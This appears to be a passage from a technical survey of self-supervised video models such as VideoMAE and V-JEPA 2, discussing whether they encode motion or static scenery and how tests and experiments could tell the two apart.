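Masked prediction avoids one form of the problem because the network has to fill in hidden parts of a clip instead of making the representations of two clips agree. Static scenery could make this task easy too. If a patch of wallpaper is hidden in one frame and visible in the next, the network only has to copy it.

Suppose a video clip of a static scene has 16 frames, and each frame hides a different random 90% of its patches. The chance that a given patch is hidden in all 16 frames is $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%. The other 81% of the scene would be visible in at least one frame, and the network could copy it from there to fill in the frames where it is hidden. VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video, avoids this by hiding the same patches in every frame. Thoker and colleagues describe the method as masking 90% of tubes, which are patches extended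 through time. Only 10% of a static scene is then visible across the whole clip.

V-JEPA, a video JEPA from Meta, also hides regions that span both space and time, but predicts their representations instead of their pixels. Where a region stays hidden throughout the clip, the network can't copy the missing scenery from another frame and has to infer it from the surroundings. If a ball moves into that region, the network can predict its path only from how it moved before it disappeared.

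Masking the same region in every frame makes it harder for a model to copy scenery from one frame to another, which is the easiest way to use static content. Static content is still useful, because wallpaper to the left of a hidden region is a good guide to the wallpaper inside it. The masking also does little to stop a model from using a camera's processing trace, which appears in every part of the picture.

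The choice of target also matters. V-JEPA's targets are learned representations, so an encoder could in principle make them easier to predict by filling them with static content, as in the moving-dot experiments. *SemanticMoments* says that self-supervised video methods, including V-JEPA, remain sensitive to the design of their prediction targets. Other masked methods use fixed targets. VideoMAE predicts pixels, which the network can't simplify. MME, another method in Thoker and colleagues' comparison, predicts the paths of moving objects and how their shapes change, so a network can't do the task using static content alone.

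Advocates of predicting representations see the redundancy of video as an advantage. *Video Representation Learning with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2024) argues that because successive frames are so similar, a JEPA can skip low-level detail and focus on the essential temporal and semantic patterns. It uses a variance and covariance regulariser and reports that this prevents collapse. But such a regulariser can't exclude slow-feature collapse, so the argument needs evidence from models tested on motion.

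### V-JEPA 2 and its successor

The best-known model of this type is *V-JEPA 2* (2025). According to *World Models* (2026), a survey, it was trained on more than a million hours of internet video and reached 77.3% accuracy on Something-Something v2. Random guessing among that dataset's 174 classes would score under 1%. The shuffling experiments suggest that the dataset tests motion much better than Kinetics-400 does. Some of its actions may still be recognisable from how the objects are arranged in one frame, so the part of the score that depends on motion may be smaller than 77.3%. But a representation that had lost most information about movement would be unlikely to support such a high score.

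The survey also reports 39.7% on Epic-Kitchens-100, where the model must predict a person's next action in a kitchen and gets credit if the right answer is among its five best guesses. This is weaker evidence about motion because a dirty plate beside a running tap suggests what comes next even in a still photograph, so retaining information about the scene helps on this test.

Robot control also tests whether the encoder keeps information about what moves. Meta trained a version called V-JEPA 2-AC on 62 hours of robot video from DROID, the dataset on which *H-JEPA*'s models collapsed onto the background. It could plan how to grasp and move objects in new environments when given images of intermediate goals. *V-JEPA 2* notes that such a planner depends on the information in the underlying representation, so some usable information about the arm and the objects must have survived pretraining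 or been recovered during training on robot video.

V-JEPA 2-AC started from an encoder trained on a wide range of internet video, so it did not have to learn its visual representation from DROID alone. Its success is therefore compatible with *H-JEPA*'s failures. Together, the results suggest that the outcome on a given dataset depends heavily on the encoder's earlier training, though the two systems differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

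None of this shows that V-JEPA 2 represents scene and motion equally. A model's representation can contain enough information about movement to identify an action and still mostly encode the setting. Testing this would require comparing how well probes recover each kind of information, or measuring how much the output changes when the frames are shuffled or restyled, as Kowal and colleagues did for supervised networks.

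*Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) describes the newer V-JEPA 2.1 as an effort to improve dense features, meaning those tied to particular places in a video, while preserving the recognition of whole clips. Among other changes, V-JEPA 2.1 also trains the network to predict the parts of the video that it can see. When Meta connected V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 to a language model using the same procedure, V-JEPA 2.1 scored lower on TemporalBench and TOMATO, two sets of questions about how things unfold in videos. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports this result and concludes that a stronger encoder does not by itself produce a model that can answer such questions.

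The drop could mean that richer features of each place displaced information about motion in a current model. But the answers come from a language model that reads the encoder's output, so the drop may have arisen there instead. *V-JEPA-LM* attributes it to the training procedure, which Meta adopted from models for still images and which uses tens of millions of captions and question-answer pairs. The language model seldom needs the direction of movement to produce a caption such as "a man opens a door", because few videos show the reverse movement.

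*V-JEPA-LM* supports this explanation. It changed the procedure and the training data, and its 8-billion-parameter models outperformed Meta's on a group of eleven video benchmarks with a twentieth of the data. If the encoder stayed the same during this training, it must already have contained the motion information, and the earlier language models failed to use it. If the training also adjusted the encoder, the motion features could be new. Probing the encoders before and after training would distinguish these possibilities.

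### Tests with identical scenery

A test can prevent a model from using scenery if the scenery gives no clue to the answer. Playing a video backwards does this almost perfectly, because the forward and reversed versions contain the same frames, so any difference in a model's answers has to come from their order. *V-JEPA-LM* uses time reversal as one of fourteen ways of altering videos to teach dynamics, none of which needs new annotation. It points out that an encoder such as SigLIP, which processes each frame separately, produces the same features for both versions in a different order. A later network therefore has to work out the direction of time from the sequence of features.

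Minimal video pairs extend the idea to other questions. The two videos in a pair look almost the same and share a question, but have different correct answers. For instance, a hand might push a cup towards a bottle in one and pull it away in the other. A model that relies on the scenery gives the same answer for both videos, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy on single videos is 50%, which could be mistaken for partial understanding. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, the model scores zero, below the 25% expected from random guessing between two answers.

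Such a test usually needs a language model to read the question, which raises the same uncertainty as with V-JEPA 2.1, because a low score may come from a weakness in either the encoder or the language model. A high score is easier to interpret, as long as the two videos don't differ in brightness, length or some other incidental way.

Tests of intuitive physics show a model a possible event and an impossible one and check whether its prediction error is larger for the impossible one, so the model doesn't have to answer questions. They suit predictive models because they use the same error that the models learned to minimise. The type of event determines how strongly success suggests that the model represents motion. If a ball vanishes in plain view, a model whose encoder recorded only which objects were present would still show a larger error. If a ball passes behind a screen and comes out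 too early, the objects before and after are the same, so the model must have kept the ball's speed to detect the problem. A single average over all kinds of events can't separate these cases. Success with clean, simulated scenes also may not carry over to cluttered ones, where the encoder has much more static detail to represent besides the ball.

For any of these tests, also scoring the model on a single frame or on shuffled frames would show how much of its result could come from scenery. If a model reaches 80% with the whole video and 75% with one frame, at most the 5-point difference is evidence that it understands motion. The difference could be small because of the test, if one frame is enough to answer most of the questions. A poor result points to the model itself only when single-frame scores on the test are low and other models do well with the whole video.

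### Varying the number of backgrounds

In the MoCo experiments, researchers changed the background and retrained the network, but nobody appears to have done the same with a predictive model on the scale of V-JEPA 2. Comparing models that are already trained can't replace such an experiment, because they differ in data, size and training task at the same time.

One design would paste the same moving people and objects onto different sets of backgrounds. In one version of the training data, every video would have its own background, as in natural footage. In the other, all the videos would share a few backgrounds. Each video would look equally natural in both versions, and its background would stay fixed during the clip, so only the background's usefulness for telling videos apart would change. The number of shared backgrounds has to be very small because, by the earlier count of shared bits,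 even 32 backgrounds would remove about half of a contrastive loss with 1,024 candidates.

If the encoder trained with few backgrounds represented motion much better, varied scenery must have displaced motion in the other encoder. Tests on Something-Something v2 and on reversed videos could measure how well each encoder represents motion, along with probes for the position and speed of the pasted objects. If both encoders represented motion equally well, masked prediction at that scale could capture both scene and motion, and the older results would apply mainly to contrastive training. Training a contrastive model with the same architecture on the same videos would show whether the training task makes the difference. An encoder may still rely on the scene even when scenery has not displaced motion, and the context and viewpoint shifts that Sarkar and colleagues defined could test for this.

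Shorter training runs might be enough for a first answer. *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* found that most supervised models reached their final balance of static and dynamic information in the first half of training. Predictive models may not do the same, since one of the models in *MotionJEPA*'s game experiments encoded a moving dinosaur early in training and lost it later.
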